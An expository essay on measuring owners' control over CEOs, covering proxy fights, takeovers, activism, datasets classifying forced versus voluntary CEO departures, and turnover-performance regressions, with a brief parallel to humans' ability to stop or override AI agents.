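# CEO turnover, takeovers and shareholder activism as evidence of owner control, and the parallel measures for AI agents

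## How shareholders can remove or redirect a manager

Shareholders own a public company in the sense that its profits and losses are theirs, but salaried managers under a chief executive officer (CEO) decide what it does. Economists call the shareholders the principal, who delegates work, and the managers the agent, who carries it out. The two do not always want the same thing, and the resulting losses are called agency costs. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) sorts these into four kinds: slack effort, perquisites such as lavish offices, growth for its own sake, and self-dealing, in which insiders take the company's money for themselves. Corporate governance is the set of laws and practices that limit these losses.

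The field dates from 1932, when Adolf Berle, a law professor, and Gardiner Means, an economist, published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They argued that the owners of America's largest companies were no longer the people who ran them. Much of the evidence came from Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which classified the 200 largest non-financial companies by who controlled them. Means put 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, under "management control", meaning that no shareholder held enough stock to dominate. In the most extreme case, the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder owned about a third of one percent, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7 percent.

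Means also explained why managers gain power when ownership is scattered. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election of directors, attend and vote without affecting the result, or sign a proxy, a form that gives someone else the right to cast the vote. The managers chose the committee that collected the proxies, so in effect they picked the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

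Berle and Means's evidence was weaker than their book's talk of a revolution suggested. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* (2019), notes that they had direct evidence that nobody held a large stake for only 21 of the 88 companies they classed as management-controlled. A federal inquiry in 1940, which had legal powers to demand ownership data, found that only 61 of the top 200 companies had no centre of ownership control. Cheffins concludes that such companies became the norm only after the Second World War. The pattern is also largely American. Ma and Shleifer note that in most other countries a family or another dominant shareholder usually controls even the big companies.

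American share ownership has since become concentrated again, this time in institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds. These institutions now own well over 70 percent of the typical US public company, according to Gilson and Gordon in *The Rise of Agency Capitalism and the Role of Shareholder Activists* (2019), and in many companies the holders of a majority of the shares would fit around a boardroom table. In principle they could act together against a CEO, but Cheffins finds that they mostly stay passive. He expects the growth of index funds to keep them so, because these funds compete on low cost and have little reason to spend money on supervising managers.

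### From shareholders to board to CEO

Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and can fire the CEO. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large US companies, puts a company's business under the direction of its board. It also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director, with or without a reason.

An important exception applies when a company divides its directors into two or three classes, with one class up for election each year. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors only for cause, so in practice they have to wait for the directors' terms to end. A challenger who wins every seat up for election in one year on a three-class board therefore needs a second annual election to get a majority.

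Under Delaware law, even a majority shareholder generally cannot dismiss a CEO directly and must instead persuade or replace the directors. John Gorman, who could vote a majority of both classes of stock in Westech Capital, a Texas financial company, used those votes in July 2014 to change the bylaws so that stockholders could remove officers themselves. He then voted the CEO, Gary Salamone, out and himself in. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, Delaware's Court of Chancery held the new bylaw invalid (Noble, 2015). Bylaws may set the procedure by which a board decides, but they may not take substantive business decisions, such as the choice of CEO, away from it. The opinion leaves room for a different arrangement where a statute or the company's charter specifically authorises one.

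### The routes, from mild to severe

The mildest route is a private conversation. A large investor asks to see the CEO or the directors, explains what is wrong, and may hint that it will sell its shares if nothing changes. This takes little beyond staff time, and it can change anything the managers or the board are willing to concede, including who is CEO. McCahery, Sautner and Starks (2015), in *Behind the Scenes*, surveyed 143 institutional investors and found that 63 percent had held direct discussions with management in the previous five years, while 45 percent had spoken to a board without the managers present. Only about 4 percent of the people they invited replied, and many of those were governance specialists, so the figures probably overstate how often the average fund does this. Still, the survey found a good deal of activity that no public record would show.

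Any shareholder can cast a protest vote at almost no cost. US companies hold a "say on pay", an advisory vote on executive pay, and shareholders can also withhold their votes from a director who is standing unopposed. Neither vote removes a director or executive by itself. Under the Delaware Code, a director stays in office until a successor is elected, the director resigns, or shareholders remove them. Some directors sign a resignation in advance that takes effect if they don't receive a set share of the vote, and the law allows that resignation to be irrevocable. Otherwise, a protest vote serves as a warning, and the board decides how to respond.

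An activist campaign is more organised and much more expensive. The activist, often a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the wealthy), buys a minority stake. Once the stake passes 5 percent, US rules require the activist to disclose its identity and aims. It then presses for a change of strategy, board seats, a new CEO or a sale of the company. In many campaigns, the company grants some of the demands, often board seats, and the activist settles before shareholders vote.

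If the two sides cannot agree, the activist can start a proxy contest by nominating rival directors and asking the other shareholders to elect them. A dissident who wins a majority of the board can replace the CEO, and one who wins a few seats gets a say in its decisions. Gantchev (2010), in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism*, put the average cost of a campaign that ends in a proxy fight at $10.71 million. He estimated that costs consume more than two-thirds of activists' returns and leave the average activist with a net gain close to zero, although the most successful quarter earn more from activism than from their other investments. Big fights now cost far more, and Booth (2025), in *Counting the cost of a proxy fight*, reports that recent battles at ExxonMobil, Disney and U.S. Steel pushed budgets into the tens of millions. Incumbents can charge their own defence to the company, as Means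 complained in 1931.

Means described the most famous early contest. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana and asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign over some past transactions. Stewart refused. He had the full support of the board and courted the 16,000 employees who owned shares, and the company declared a 50 percent stock dividend at a time that helped him. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers and wrote to the stockholders asking for their proxies. Four days before the election, both sides were reportedly claiming some kind of majority. Rockefeller's candidates won 65 percent of the votes cast, and Stewart lost his position.

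A hostile takeover is the most drastic way to remove a manager. A bidder, usually another company or an investor with borrowed money, offers to buy shares directly from their owners against the board's wishes. Because shares carry votes, a bidder who buys a majority can elect a new board and install new managers. A controlling stake in a large company can cost billions of dollars. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500 companies lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s, though not all of them to hostile bids. Boards adopted defences such as the poison pill, which threatens to dilute the stake of any buyer who crosses a set threshold without the board's consent.

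### The free-rider problem

All of these routes have a free-rider problem. Whoever intervenes pays the whole cost, while every shareholder gains in proportion to their holding, so the others can benefit without paying.

In an example from *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019), an investor owns 10 percent of a company whose shares are worth 0 in total under the present managers. With control, the investor could raise that value to 100, at a private cost of 8. The investor's shares would gain 10, leaving a profit of 2, and the other shareholders would gain 90 and pay nothing. If the cost were 11, the improvement would still leave shareholders as a group 89 better off, but the investor would lose 1, so nobody would make it.

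A takeover looks like the obvious fix, since a bidder who owns more of the company keeps more of the gain. Burkart and Lee, following a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, show why it isn't. Let the same investor bid for another 40 percent. The small shareholders expect the company to be worth 100 once the bid succeeds, and each of them thinks that their own decision to sell will not affect the outcome, so they refuse any price below that. The bidder pays 40 for shares that will be worth 40. The profit is

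(0.1 + 0.4) × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 8 = 2,

exactly what the activist made. The activist's fellow shareholders free-ride after the improvement, and the bidder's do it beforehand, through the price.

When the investor can choose how much effort to make, a takeover can create more value than activism but earn the investor less. Suppose a modest effort costs 7 and raises the company's value to 100, while a large effort costs 20 and raises it to 200. An activist with a 10 percent stake earns 3 from the modest effort and nothing from the large one, so chooses the modest one. A bidder who ends up with half the company prefers the large effort, because half of the extra 100 in value exceeds the extra cost of 13. The small shareholders anticipate this and hold out for a price based on 200, which reduces the bidder's profit to 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0.

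This simplified model assumes that both investors are equally able and that neither faces special legal obstacles. Burkart and Lee use it to show that changes that make activism easier can reduce the number of hostile bids while increasing the number of activist campaigns. A researcher who counted only bids would miss the increase in campaigns and conclude that owners were intervening less. The investors surveyed by McCahery and colleagues also named free-riding as one of the two biggest obstacles to intervening, along with legal concerns about acting in concert with other shareholders.

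### Removal, redirection and unused power

Removing a manager means giving the job to someone else, while redirecting one means getting the same person to do something different, such as dropping an acquisition or returning cash to shareholders. Owners may care much more about redirection. Removal is easier for researchers to see, because a company has to announce a new CEO, whereas a CEO who quietly shelves a plan after a difficult meeting may leave no trace. Private pressure and protest votes mostly redirect managers, takeovers usually remove them, and campaigns and proxy contests can do either.

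Holding a power also differs from using it. In *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* (1932), a chapter of their book, Berle and Means distinguished having an interest in a business, having power over it, and acting on it. They observed that someone who does nothing can still be an owner but can hardly be called a manager. Control falls under power, since Means had defined it as the "actual power to select the board of directors", which someone can hold for decades without using.

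For example, Rockefeller had substantial control of Standard Oil of Indiana for years before 1929, but there was no proxy fight to count until that year. The fight showed that his power was real. Means wrote that if Stewart had won, the conclusion would have been that management was in control. The earlier years would then have looked like the period in which Rockefeller lost control. Threats to sell are also hard to count. McCahery and colleagues point out that if managers believe a large investor will sell, they give way and the sale never happens.

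So researchers count what they can: dismissals, hostile bids, campaigns and votes against directors. But a low rate can mean that owners have firm control or that they have none, so it is unclear which of these rates, if any, shows whether owners could still remove or redirect a manager if they wanted to. People who delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, now face the same problem. They can stop an agent partway through a task, reject its decisions or withdraw its permissions, and software logs can record how often they do. As with Standard Oil's quiet years, a log in which people hardly ever step in doesn't show whether they still could.

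## Departure records: telling forced exits from voluntary ones

When a company announces a new CEO, it rarely gives the real reason the old one left. On August 13, 2024, Starbucks announced that its CEO, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" as CEO and board member, effective immediately. He was 57 and had been CEO for one year and five months, during which the share price had fallen more than 20 percent. In *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, the research firm exechange, which rates departures by how likely it is that the board pushed the CEO out, gives this as a typical case of a likely ouster. Few people would disagree, but Starbucks did not admit to firing him when it said he was "stepping down". A researcher who counts dismissals has to make this sort of inference hundreds or thousands of times, often with less evidence.

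In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning*, David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts examined 1,399 CEO departures from US public companies between 2017 and 2021. The terms companies used most often were "retired", "resigned" and "stepped down", in that order. According to exechange's ratings, each term covered some CEOs who had plainly chosen to leave and others whom the board had almost certainly forced out. Only words like "terminated" or "removed" clearly meant a dismissal.

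Both the board and the CEO have reasons to describe a forced exit vaguely. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, point out that calling an exit voluntary can protect the CEO's severance and retirement package. A forced exit might also invalidate a noncompete clause, which stops a former CEO from working for a rival. The board wants a calm handover, and the CEO wants to save face. A CEO who owns a lot of stock or has allies among the directors can bargain over how the company describes the exit.

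### Parrino's rules

Most finance researchers use some version of the rules in Parrino (1997), *CEO turnover and outside succession*. As exechange's *State of research* describes them, they work like this:

1. If the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the company fired the CEO or forced them out, or that the CEO left over unspecified policy differences, the departure is forced.
2. If there is no such report and the CEO is 60 or older, the departure is voluntary.
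3. If the CEO is under 60, the departure is provisionally forced when the *Journal* does not attribute it to death, poor health or a new position. It is also provisionally forced when the CEO is said to be retiring but the company gave less than six months' notice.
4. The researcher then searches the business and trade press for more about the provisional cases. A case becomes voluntary if the CEO took a comparable job elsewhere, or left for personal or business reasons that had nothing to do with the company's activities.

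So a CEO's retirement at 58 on three months' notice counts as forced unless the search finds an innocent explanation, while a retirement at 61 on the same notice counts as voluntary. Researchers have since adjusted the details. According to exechange, a 2015 dissertation by Johan Maharjan cut the notice period to two months and also counted exits triggered by scandals, investigations or class action lawsuits as forced.

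Economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, whom exechange quotes, think the departures that Parrino's rules class as forced probably were forced. They worry about the departures the rules miss, where the board applied pressure and no reporter found out.

Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015) also object, in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, that the CEO's age decides how most departures are classified, because press reports of an ouster are rare. A 59-year-old and a 60-year-old who leave in identical circumstances end up in opposite categories, but they found no sudden jump in retirements at 60 that would justify the cutoff.

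Their other, more serious complaint is that a company's performance affects whether reporters call an exit an ouster. If two boards push out their CEOs after the same kind of quarrel, reporters are more likely to call it an ouster at the company whose shares have halved than at the one whose shares have doubled. A researcher who then tests whether dismissals follow poor performance will find a link that the reporters partly created. That test is the main way of judging whether boards hold CEOs to account, so the bias makes CEOs look more accountable than they are.

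### Shen and Cannella's rule

Management scholars have mostly followed a different rule, which Wei Shen and Albert Cannella published in 2002. Some earlier researchers had relied on age alone and treated anyone who left before about 65 as dismissed. That rule counts too many ordinary retirements as dismissals, such as when a CEO hands over the job at 62 or 63 and stays on as chairman for a couple of years.

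Shen and Cannella therefore added a second test, reasoning that a company is unlikely to keep a CEO on its board after firing them. Under the combined rule, an early exit points to a dismissal only if the CEO also leaves the board. Researchers who use the rule normally exclude exits caused by death, illness or a move to an equivalent job elsewhere.

Narasimhan's exit from Starbucks would probably count as forced under either approach, because he was under 60, left without notice and gave up his board seat when he left. Harder cases can count as forced under one rule and voluntary under the other. Until recently, it was difficult to check how often this happened, because each research team gathered its own data and few published them.

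### An open database of departures

To fix this, Gentry and colleagues built a database of 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018 from companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US public companies. An automated news search returned 28,424 articles, and hired online workers picked out the 5,242 that were about the departure in question. Undergraduates, supervised by doctoral students, then read the articles and company filings and gave each departure one of eight codes. When the pandemic ended the in-person work, an outside company coded the last 1,287 cases and the doctoral students checked them remotely.

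| Code | Reason for departure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death in office | 48 |
| 2 | Illness | 69 |
| 3 | Dismissal for job performance | 870 |
| 4 | Dismissal for personal conduct | 153 |
| 5 | Retirement | 2,193 |
| 6 | New job or venture | 117 |
| 7 | Other, such as a merger or the end of an interim term | 649 |
| 8 | No usable documents | 42 |

Codes 7 and 8 give little information about whether boards forced an exit, so the shares here are based on the 3,450 exits in codes 1 to 6. Boards dismissed the CEO for performance in 25 percent of these exits (870 ÷ 3,450). Including dismissals for conduct raises the share to 30 percent (1,023 ÷ 3,450).

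The paper isn't consistent about which of these it uses. Its text counts both codes 3 and 4 as dismissals, but its table reports a mean of 0.25 for the 3,450 exits, which matches code 3 alone. Dividing both codes by all 4,141 departures also gives 25 percent, so either the mean or the number of exits could be wrong. Anyone citing this database for the claim that boards force out a quarter of departing CEOs should check which dismissals and departures they are counting.

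To test the coding, an MBA student who had not worked on the original data recoded 200 cases and agreed with the first coders on 87 percent of them. That is good agreement for judgments of this kind, but coders who read similar documents under the same instructions can agree and still be wrong. For example, they would all miss a dismissal that never reached the press. The coders also assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it, so they probably undercounted dismissals.

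Every entry links to its sources, so other researchers can challenge a code, and the team can change it when new facts come out. Many of the conduct dismissals could be identified only later, sometimes long after the CEO had left. The team first posted the data in February 2021. A November 2023 version runs to 2022, and the October 2024 version, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*, runs to 2023.

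Other teams have built similar datasets. Chulkov and Barron (2022), in *Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over 1992-2019*, sort news explanations into five categories and keep "resigned" apart from "fired", so users have to decide how many of the resignations were voluntary. Zhang, Mount and Zhang (2025), in *A database of chief financial officer turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms*, cover CFOs from 2000 to 2022. They find that CFO departures follow different patterns from CEO departures but that the two are linked, so a study of CEOs alone can miss part of a change in a firm's leadership.

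### Where researchers disagree about the same departure

Gentry and colleagues also compared their dataset with three that other scholars had used in published papers, which they call Samples 1, 2 and 3 because they promised the owners anonymity. The correlations between the four sets of dismissal codes ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean complete agreement and 0 no relationship. The codes in any two datasets differed for between 10 and 25 percent of the departures they had in common.

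A disagreement rate of 20 percent greatly lowers the correlation between datasets because dismissals are a minority of departures. If two datasets cover the same 100 departures and each lists 25 dismissals, disagreement on 20 cases means that each has 10 dismissals the other lacks, and they share only 15. The correlation is then about 0.47, within the range that Gentry and colleagues found.

Gentry and colleagues examined the disagreements and found four causes. The first was the board-seat test. Donald Peterson stepped down as CEO of Avaya, a telecommunications company, in late July 2006, when he was 57. He stayed on as chairman until the end of September, so Sample 3 classified his exit as voluntary. But press coverage tied the change to the company's results, after quarterly net income dropped to $44 million from $194 million a year earlier. Soon after Peterson left, Avaya revised its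 involuntary separation plan for top executives, and in early 2007 it went through a major restructuring. Gentry and colleagues conclude that the board forced him out and let him keep his seat for two months.

They are probably right, but the argument relies heavily on Avaya's poor results. If coders treat poor results as evidence of a dismissal, they introduce the same bias as the reporters, and some of the link between dismissals and performance will come from the coding.

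Ray Irani was 75 and had run Occidental Petroleum for 20 years when large institutional investors were calling for change in 2010. That October, the board announced that he would hand over to the company's president. He did so at the annual meeting in May 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman. His age, the long notice period and his continued board seat fit an ordinary retirement, and his exit is coded as one in Sample 1, but Gentry and colleagues call it a negotiated ouster. Irani later failed to win enough votes to remain a director and resigned at once, although *Forbes* still described him in 2015 as Occidental's largest single shareholder.

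In this case, shareholders pressed for a new CEO and got one, but a count based on age and board seats would not classify the departure as forced. Forcing out a powerful CEO would show owners' strength most clearly, but powerful CEOs are also best able to negotiate an exit that looks like retirement.

Relying on age alone also caused problems. Some researchers assume that anyone over 64 left voluntarily and don't look further. Raymond Mason, a founder of the investment firm Legg Mason, was 71 when the company announced in January 2008 that he was leaving as CEO with immediate effect. The coverage was mostly admiring, but within weeks the financial press was describing the company as troubled. Sample 1 listed the departure as voluntary. Gentry and colleagues think its suddenness should at least have prompted a closer look.

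Researchers also differ over dismissals for misconduct. iGate, a technology company, terminated its CEO over sexual harassment charges, but Sample 2 listed the exit as an ordinary succession. A separate code for misconduct helps, but an exit can have two causes. Best Buy said in 2012 that its CEO, Brian Dunn, had left because he broke company policy on personal conduct, and that his departure was unrelated to the company's operations. But sales had been falling for months, and Gentry and colleagues suspect that the board might have been more lenient with Dunn if the company had been doing better.

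The rest were plain mistakes. For example, Sample 2 listed Thomas Seifert as a dismissed CEO, but he had served as interim CEO of the chipmaker AMD, gone back to his job as finance chief and resigned from the company months later.

These differences affect the results. Gentry and colleagues ran the same statistical model on all four datasets and found a link between weak share performance and dismissal in each, but its size varied. A fall from the 75th to the 25th percentile of stock performance was associated with a 52 percent rise in the probability of dismissal in their own data and a 68 percent rise in Sample 2. Downgrades by stock analysts predicted dismissal in three of the datasets but not in the fourth.

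### Dismissals that never reach the press

All these datasets depend on what companies and journalists disclose, but a few researchers have seen more. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do*, read a year of uncensored board minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. During that year, four of the companies replaced their CEO or were in the process of doing so. In at least two of these cases, the board had clearly forced the CEO to leave, but nothing in the public record showed it.

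In one case, a young CEO was good at launching projects and raising money for them but bad at daily operations and employee relations. The operating figures got so poor that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed that they had the wrong person, and some told the CEO so several times. The CEO looked for another executive job and found a rewarding one. The company announced that the CEO had decided to accept a new position and expressed thanks for the CEO's contribution.

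Parrino's rules class a departure as voluntary if the CEO leaves for a comparable job. Some CEOs do leave for better offers, but the rule can also misclassify forced exits, because a CEO whom the board has quietly told to go has good reason to find another job before leaving.

Two hidden dismissals out of four aren't enough to estimate how often this happens at American companies, particularly since the companies in question are state-owned, but they do show that the problem exists. The same boards departed from management's proposals, wholly or in part, in only 2.5 percent of their decisions, so a tally of their votes would have made them look passive even in a year when they removed CEOs.

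*Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) used a larger sample, drawn from investors' confidential reports on 473 private-equity-backed companies in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The reports recorded whether the board had fired the CEO or had tried to persuade them to stay, so there was no need to guess which exits were forced. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that in an earlier version of this study, 94 percent of departures were forced. They add that this figure doesn't carry over to public companies, because private equity investors often buy a business intending to replace its CEO.

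Fee and colleagues looked for indirect signs of forced exits in 6,787 CEO changes at American public companies between 1991 and 2007, after excluding deaths, illness, acquisitions and immediate moves to an executive job elsewhere. News articles described only about 8 percent of these changes as forced. Among S&P 1500 companies, exits with a severance payment or similar deal were about three times as common as exits the press called forced. Some of these deals were consulting agreements, which a company might also offer to a CEO who retires willingly, so they are an imperfect sign of dismissal. Still, a gap that large suggests that the press misses many forced exits.

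They also checked what happened to the CEOs next. If most of the apparently voluntary departures really were voluntary, those CEOs should have done better afterwards than the ones the press described as fired. Among CEOs under 60, only 5.3 percent of the apparently voluntary leavers were among the top four executives at another public company within four years, compared with 6.9 percent of those openly fired. The second figure is based on only 29 people, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that the apparently voluntary leavers did better.

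Many of the CEOs who appeared to leave voluntarily and took no other senior post may have chosen to retire, so Fee and colleagues looked at those who did take one. The median CEO in this group moved to a job with an estimated 77 percent of the old job's pay. This suggests that some of them were forced out, but the sample excluded CEOs who went straight to another employer, who were among the most likely to have done well, even if there were only a few of them. A CEO who left by choice could also end up in a worse job. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2018), in *New evidence on managerial labor markets*, found that CEOs who had been especially attached to their old company tended to have the poorest prospects afterwards. Some of what they knew was probably valuable only there.

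Fee and colleagues recommend treating a departure as involuntary unless strong evidence shows otherwise, and using age to allow for ordinary retirements. Gentry's coders assumed the opposite. Evidence from minutes, severance and later careers suggests that their 30 percent figure is too low, but does not show by how much. Some economists now avoid the question of who ended the relationship and instead estimate performance-induced turnover, meaning departures that would not have happened if the company had performed well.

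## Regression evidence: how poor performance changes the chance of departure

A list of departures shows how often CEOs leave, but not whether they leave because the company did badly. To find that out, researchers estimate turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the probability of a CEO's departure rises as the company's performance falls.

The data usually have one row for each CEO in each year. The row records whether the CEO left (1) or stayed (0) and how the company had performed, often measured by its share return compared with the rest of its industry. A straight line fitted to zeros and ones can give probabilities below 0 or above 1, so researchers fit an S-shaped curve instead. In a probit regression, the curve is

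P(departure) = Φ(a + bx),

where x is performance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A logit regression uses a slightly different curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)). In both cases, a computer finds the values of a and b that make the observed departures most likely. A negative b means that CEOs leave more often when performance is worse.

Because the line is curved, b doesn't translate into a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose a is −1.6, b is −0.4 and performance is measured in standard deviations from the industry average. A CEO whose company matches its industry then has a 5.5 percent chance of leaving that year. The chance is 11.5 percent at one standard deviation below the average and 2.3 percent at one above. To make results comparable, researchers often report the difference in the chance of departure between the worst- and best-performing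 tenths of companies.

By that measure, the traditional estimates are small. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) reports that in earlier studies the annual probability of forced turnover was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst performance decile than in the best. Even a CEO with terrible results could expect to keep the job for another year. The economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy concluded in 1990 that the threat of dismissal gave CEOs little incentive to perform. Others attributed the small difference to entrenchment, meaning that managers were protected from dismissal even when shareholders would have wanted it.

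The link between poor performance and CEO turnover is well established, though its size is open to dispute. Fee and colleagues found more turnover after poor performance under every definition of a forced exit they tried, whether they measured share returns as raw figures, logarithms or percentile ranks.

### Using the best performers as a baseline

Jenter and Lewellen argue that the traditional estimates are too low because they leave out every departure that researchers have classed as voluntary. They instead count all departures, however classed, and use the departure rate at the most successful companies to estimate how often CEOs leave for reasons unrelated to performance, such as reaching retirement age. They count departures above that rate at less successful companies as performance induced.

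Let P(other) be the probability that a CEO leaves in a given year for reasons unrelated to performance, and P(induced) the probability that poor performance ends the CEO's time in the job. If the two are independent, the total probability of departure is

P(turnover) = P(other) + P(induced) − P(other) × P(induced).

The last term avoids double counting. A 65-year-old might have been about to retire in the same year that the board would have fired them, and that is still only one departure. Rearranging gives

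P(induced) = (P(turnover) − P(other)) / (1 − P(other)).

Suppose that 20 percent of CEOs leave each year at poorly performing companies and 8 percent leave at the top performers. Then P(induced) is (0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 13 percent. Out of 100 CEOs at the poor performers, 8 would have left anyway, and 12 of the remaining 92 left.

Jenter and Lewellen gave each performance decile its own term in the regression because an ordinary probit can't estimate the baseline. A probit's predicted chance of departure approaches zero as performance improves, which would imply that the CEO of a sufficiently successful company never retires. Their main sample had 2,727 departures in 23,399 CEO-years at large, mid-sized and small US public companies between 1993 and 2011. They measured performance over three years and controlled for company size, dividends, and the CEO's age and tenure.

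The estimated departure rate was 7.7 percent a year in the best performance decile and 18.7 percent in the worst. By the formula, performance-induced turnover was about 12 percent in the worst decile. It averaged 4.4 percent a year across all companies, out of a total departure rate of 11.7 percent, so poor performance accounted for 38 percent of departures.

That calculation assumes that no departure in the best decile was related to performance. Jenter and Lewellen also tried a method without this assumption, which fits two probit curves at once, one for exits that become rarer as performance improves and one for exits that don't depend on performance. This raised the estimate to 6.4 percent a year, or 55 percent of all departures. On simulated data with known rates, the two-curve method recovered the rates almost exactly, while the decile method slightly underestimated them. The two-curve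 method is less reliable in small samples because it depends heavily on the few CEOs who leave very successful companies.

Both estimates are well above the 13 to 21 percent of departures that most earlier studies classed as forced. The difference comes from exits classed as voluntary under Parrino's rules. The annual rate of these exits was 6.8 percent among the top 5 percent of performers and 13.7 percent among the bottom 5 percent. If they were all ordinary retirements and career moves, the rate would have no obvious reason to double. *Performance-induced CEO Turnover in China*, a study of Chinese listed companies, similarly found that most exits among the weaker performers were performance induced, including those labelled voluntary.

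### What happens to the evidence of entrenchment

Counting departures this way also changes which CEOs look protected. The table gives Jenter and Lewellen's estimates of the percentage of CEOs who leave each year through forced turnover, classified by Parrino's rules, and through performance-induced turnover, estimated with the two-curve method.

| CEOs | Forced | Performance induced |
|---|---|---|
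| All | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| At the 5th percentile of performance | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| In year 2 of tenure | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| In years 7–8 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| In year 17 or later | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Founders | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Non-founders | 3.1 | 6.9 |

Forced turnover falls by 78 percent between a CEO's second and seventeenth years in the job, while performance-induced turnover falls by only about a quarter. The age cutoff in Parrino's rules would produce some of the decline in forced turnover even if boards never became more lenient, because long-serving CEOs are older. Researchers had read that decline as a sign that CEOs become entrenched, perhaps by filling the board with allies.

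Founders appear to have slightly lower forced turnover than other CEOs and slightly higher performance-induced turnover, but neither difference is statistically significant. Some founders may have chosen to leave after a few bad years. The figures therefore show that founders often leave when the company does badly, but not that anyone could have forced them out.

Jenter and Lewellen also identified 412 CEOs who were in office at the end of a period of corporate misconduct that later came to light, such as false accounts or backdated stock options. In the model, misconduct raised the yearly probability of performance-induced turnover from 6.2 to 16.5 percent, even after allowing for the fall in the share price. It had no significant effect on other departures, which suggests that boards tolerated misconduct when performance was good enough.

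The same study found a similar pattern around activist campaigns. In 209 cases in which an activist disclosed a stake of more than 5 percent, performance-induced turnover rose from 6.3 to 11.9 percent a year. The activists may not have caused the whole increase, because they choose their targets and may prefer companies whose boards are already losing patience. An activist may also have been pressing for a change in private before disclosing the stake.

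### How the baseline could mislead

The method assumes that departures at the best-performing companies are unrelated to performance. Jenter and Lewellen describe two ways this assumption could fail, both of which would make their estimates too low. A CEO in the top decile might still have left because the results weren't even better. Other companies might also hire successful CEOs away, which would inflate the baseline, though this seems to be rare.

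They give two more reasons to think their estimates are too low. Boards know things about a CEO that the share price doesn't reflect, so returns are an imperfect measure of what boards act on. Also, if investors expect a board to replace a weak CEO, they may bid the shares up beforehand, and the departure then seems to follow better performance than it did.

But the estimates could also be too high. For example, a CEO's illness might cause both poor results and an early exit, and the method would count that exit as performance induced. Boards might also persuade their most successful CEOs to stay past the normal retirement age. The baseline would then be too low for everyone else, and a CEO with average results who retired on schedule could count as a performance-induced departure. That fits the definition, since the CEO would have stayed if the results had been outstanding, but few people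 would call it discipline.

Most of the effect probably comes from poor performance rather than from boards holding on to a few stars. The departure rate falls by 3.3 percentage points between the worst decile and the second worst, but by only 0.6 points between the second best and the best, where it should drop sharply if boards were mainly keeping stars. The harder problem for assessing owner control is that the method can't distinguish CEOs whom the board pushed out from those who quit because they were tired of failing. It therefore shows that poor performance ends many CEOs' tenures, but not how many of those departures the owners or their directors brought about.

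### Do boards judge the manager or the manager's luck?

An oil company's shares can halve because the oil price has collapsed. To judge its CEO, the board should compare the company with other oil companies and ignore the part of the fall they all shared. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. If boards don't do it, some of the link between performance and dismissal reflects bad luck.

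In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) tested whether boards judge CEOs only against their industry peers, using 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary exits from 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009. They split each company's share return into a part predicted by its industry's returns and a remainder specific to the company, then estimated how each part affected the rate of forced turnover. If boards judged CEOs only against their peers, the industry part should have had no effect.

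When industry performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability that a CEO was forced out doubled. Boards did make some allowance for industry conditions. Coefficients in the *Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2014) imply that a company-specific return 10 percentage points lower raised the dismissal rate over the following year by about 29 percent, while the same fall caused by the industry raised it by about 17 percent.

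The obvious explanation is that boards blame CEOs for things they didn't cause. Jenter and Kanaan considered one alternative in which the boards would be behaving sensibly. In an industry with only a few large companies, a CEO's decisions can affect competitors, for instance by starting a price war, so the industry's results may be partly the CEO's doing. But industry results still had a large effect on dismissals at companies that made up less than 1 percent of their industry, which are too small to influence those results.

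The other possibility is that a downturn reveals whether a CEO is competent, or calls for skills the CEO lacks. Better industry conditions made dismissal much less likely for CEOs trailing their peers but had little effect on those who were ahead. That fits the idea that falling behind in a recession reveals more about a CEO than falling behind in a boom. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010), by the economists Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen, presents a model of how such dismissals could be efficient. But if boards were learning about competence, the effect should be larger for new CEOs, about whom they have the most to learn, and Jenter and Kanaan found that it wasn't.

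Research on particular shocks gives this explanation some support. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* examined large tariff cuts, which expose an industry to foreign competition through no fault of its managers. Forced turnover rose afterwards, but the companies that dismissed their CEOs then improved more than similar companies that kept theirs. *Blown Away by Hurricane Katrina* examined dismissals at more than 2,500 US companies after major natural disasters. Dismissals rose only among CEOs who had already been doing worse than their peers. The paper's explanation is that a disaster gave boards a publicly acceptable excuse for a dismissal that might otherwise have been controversial.

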